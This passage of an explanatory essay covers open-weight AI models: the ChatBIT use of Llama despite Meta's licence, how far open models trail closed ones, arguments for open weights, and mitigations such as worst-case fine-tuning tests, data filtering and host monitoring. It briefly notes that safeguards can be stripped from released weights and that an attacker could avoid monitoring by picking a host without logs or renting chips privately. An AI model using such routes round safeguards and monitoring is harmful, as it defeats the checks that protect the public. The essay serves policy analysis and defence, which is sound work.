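A developer can still attach conditions to the download. Meta's licence for Llama banned military use and espionage, among other things. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang of Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that Chinese researchers had used an early version anyway. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers trained the model further on military dialogues to build ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

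This was a purpose violation, though it may not have been very useful to the researchers. ChatBIT's additional training used only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. The news came out because journalists read a paper the researchers had published about their work. If the researchers had kept quiet, Meta would have had no way of knowing.

Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and it could do little else. If a user broke the licence terms, Meta could end the agreement and the user would then have to delete the model, but Meta could not check whether anybody had. It could have sued, though it had little chance of enforcing a judgment against a Chinese military institute. It could also have stopped releasing weights, but that would have denied new models to every other user without removing the copies already downloaded.

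Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The change mattered to them because government departments and large contractors have lawyers who check licences. A licence of this kind mostly restrains users who want to obey it or who have something to lose in court.

### Months behind the closed models

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the strongest publicly available closed models on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

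If Epoch AI's figure held for the models that Anthropic released in June, people could download a model with similar hacking skills around the turn of the year. This estimate is rough because an average gap may not apply to every skill, and some closed models are not sold to the public. But it suggests that safeguards on a hosted model mainly give defenders more time, which is also the aim of Project Glasswing.

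The Llama case also has a different significance now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese military laboratory no longer needs an American company's weights, and an American licence would not bind it.

### The case for open weights

The June shutdown is an argument for open weights, because a company running a downloaded model on its own computers would have lost nothing on 12 June, whatever the nationality of its staff. European governments have the same interest in open weights on a larger scale, since they cannot stop the US government from sending another letter.

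Open weights also help with privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs a model itself does not have to trust an AI company with its prompts, or argue about whether 30 days of storage is too long. Outside researchers can use open weights to study how a model's refusals work, look for hidden faults and repeat each other's experiments on a model that the developer cannot quietly change. Much of what the public knows about how easily safeguards can be removed comes from such work, including *BadLlama*.

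The same facts that produce these benefits also make misuse hard to stop. The hospital has privacy because the developer has no log, and a hacker gets that privacy too. Whether a release is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on what the model can do without its safeguards. Releasing a weak model carries little risk, and the case for openness is strong. If a model could find and exploit flaws as well as Mythos, its developer would need much better evidence before releasing it, because the developer could not correct a mistake afterwards.

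### What developers and hosts can still do

The most important check is to test the model after modifying it as a hostile user would. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. This kind of test is far more relevant than counting how often the released model refuses. Its weakness is that outsiders have years to improve on the developer's attempt, with methods and tools that may not exist yet.

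Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less latent capability to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training several fairly small models. The models did about as well as others on unrelated tests and resisted substantial further training on the missing subject. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

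Filtering training data works better for limiting a model's skills in biology than in hacking. A developer can drop specialised papers on viruses without making the model much worse at anything else, but Mythos Preview's security skills came from general training in programming and reasoning, which the developer couldn't remove without ruining the product.

Once an open-weight model is released, only whoever runs it can monitor how it is used. The largest of these models need several expensive AI chips, so many people use them through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The host can keep logs, add filters and ban customers, much as Anthropic does. It can also take a model off its service, although that does not affect copies elsewhere. A careful attacker would choose a host that keeps no records, or rent chips and run the model privately. If the attacker rents chips, the data-centre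 company may see only that a customer is using a lot of computing power.
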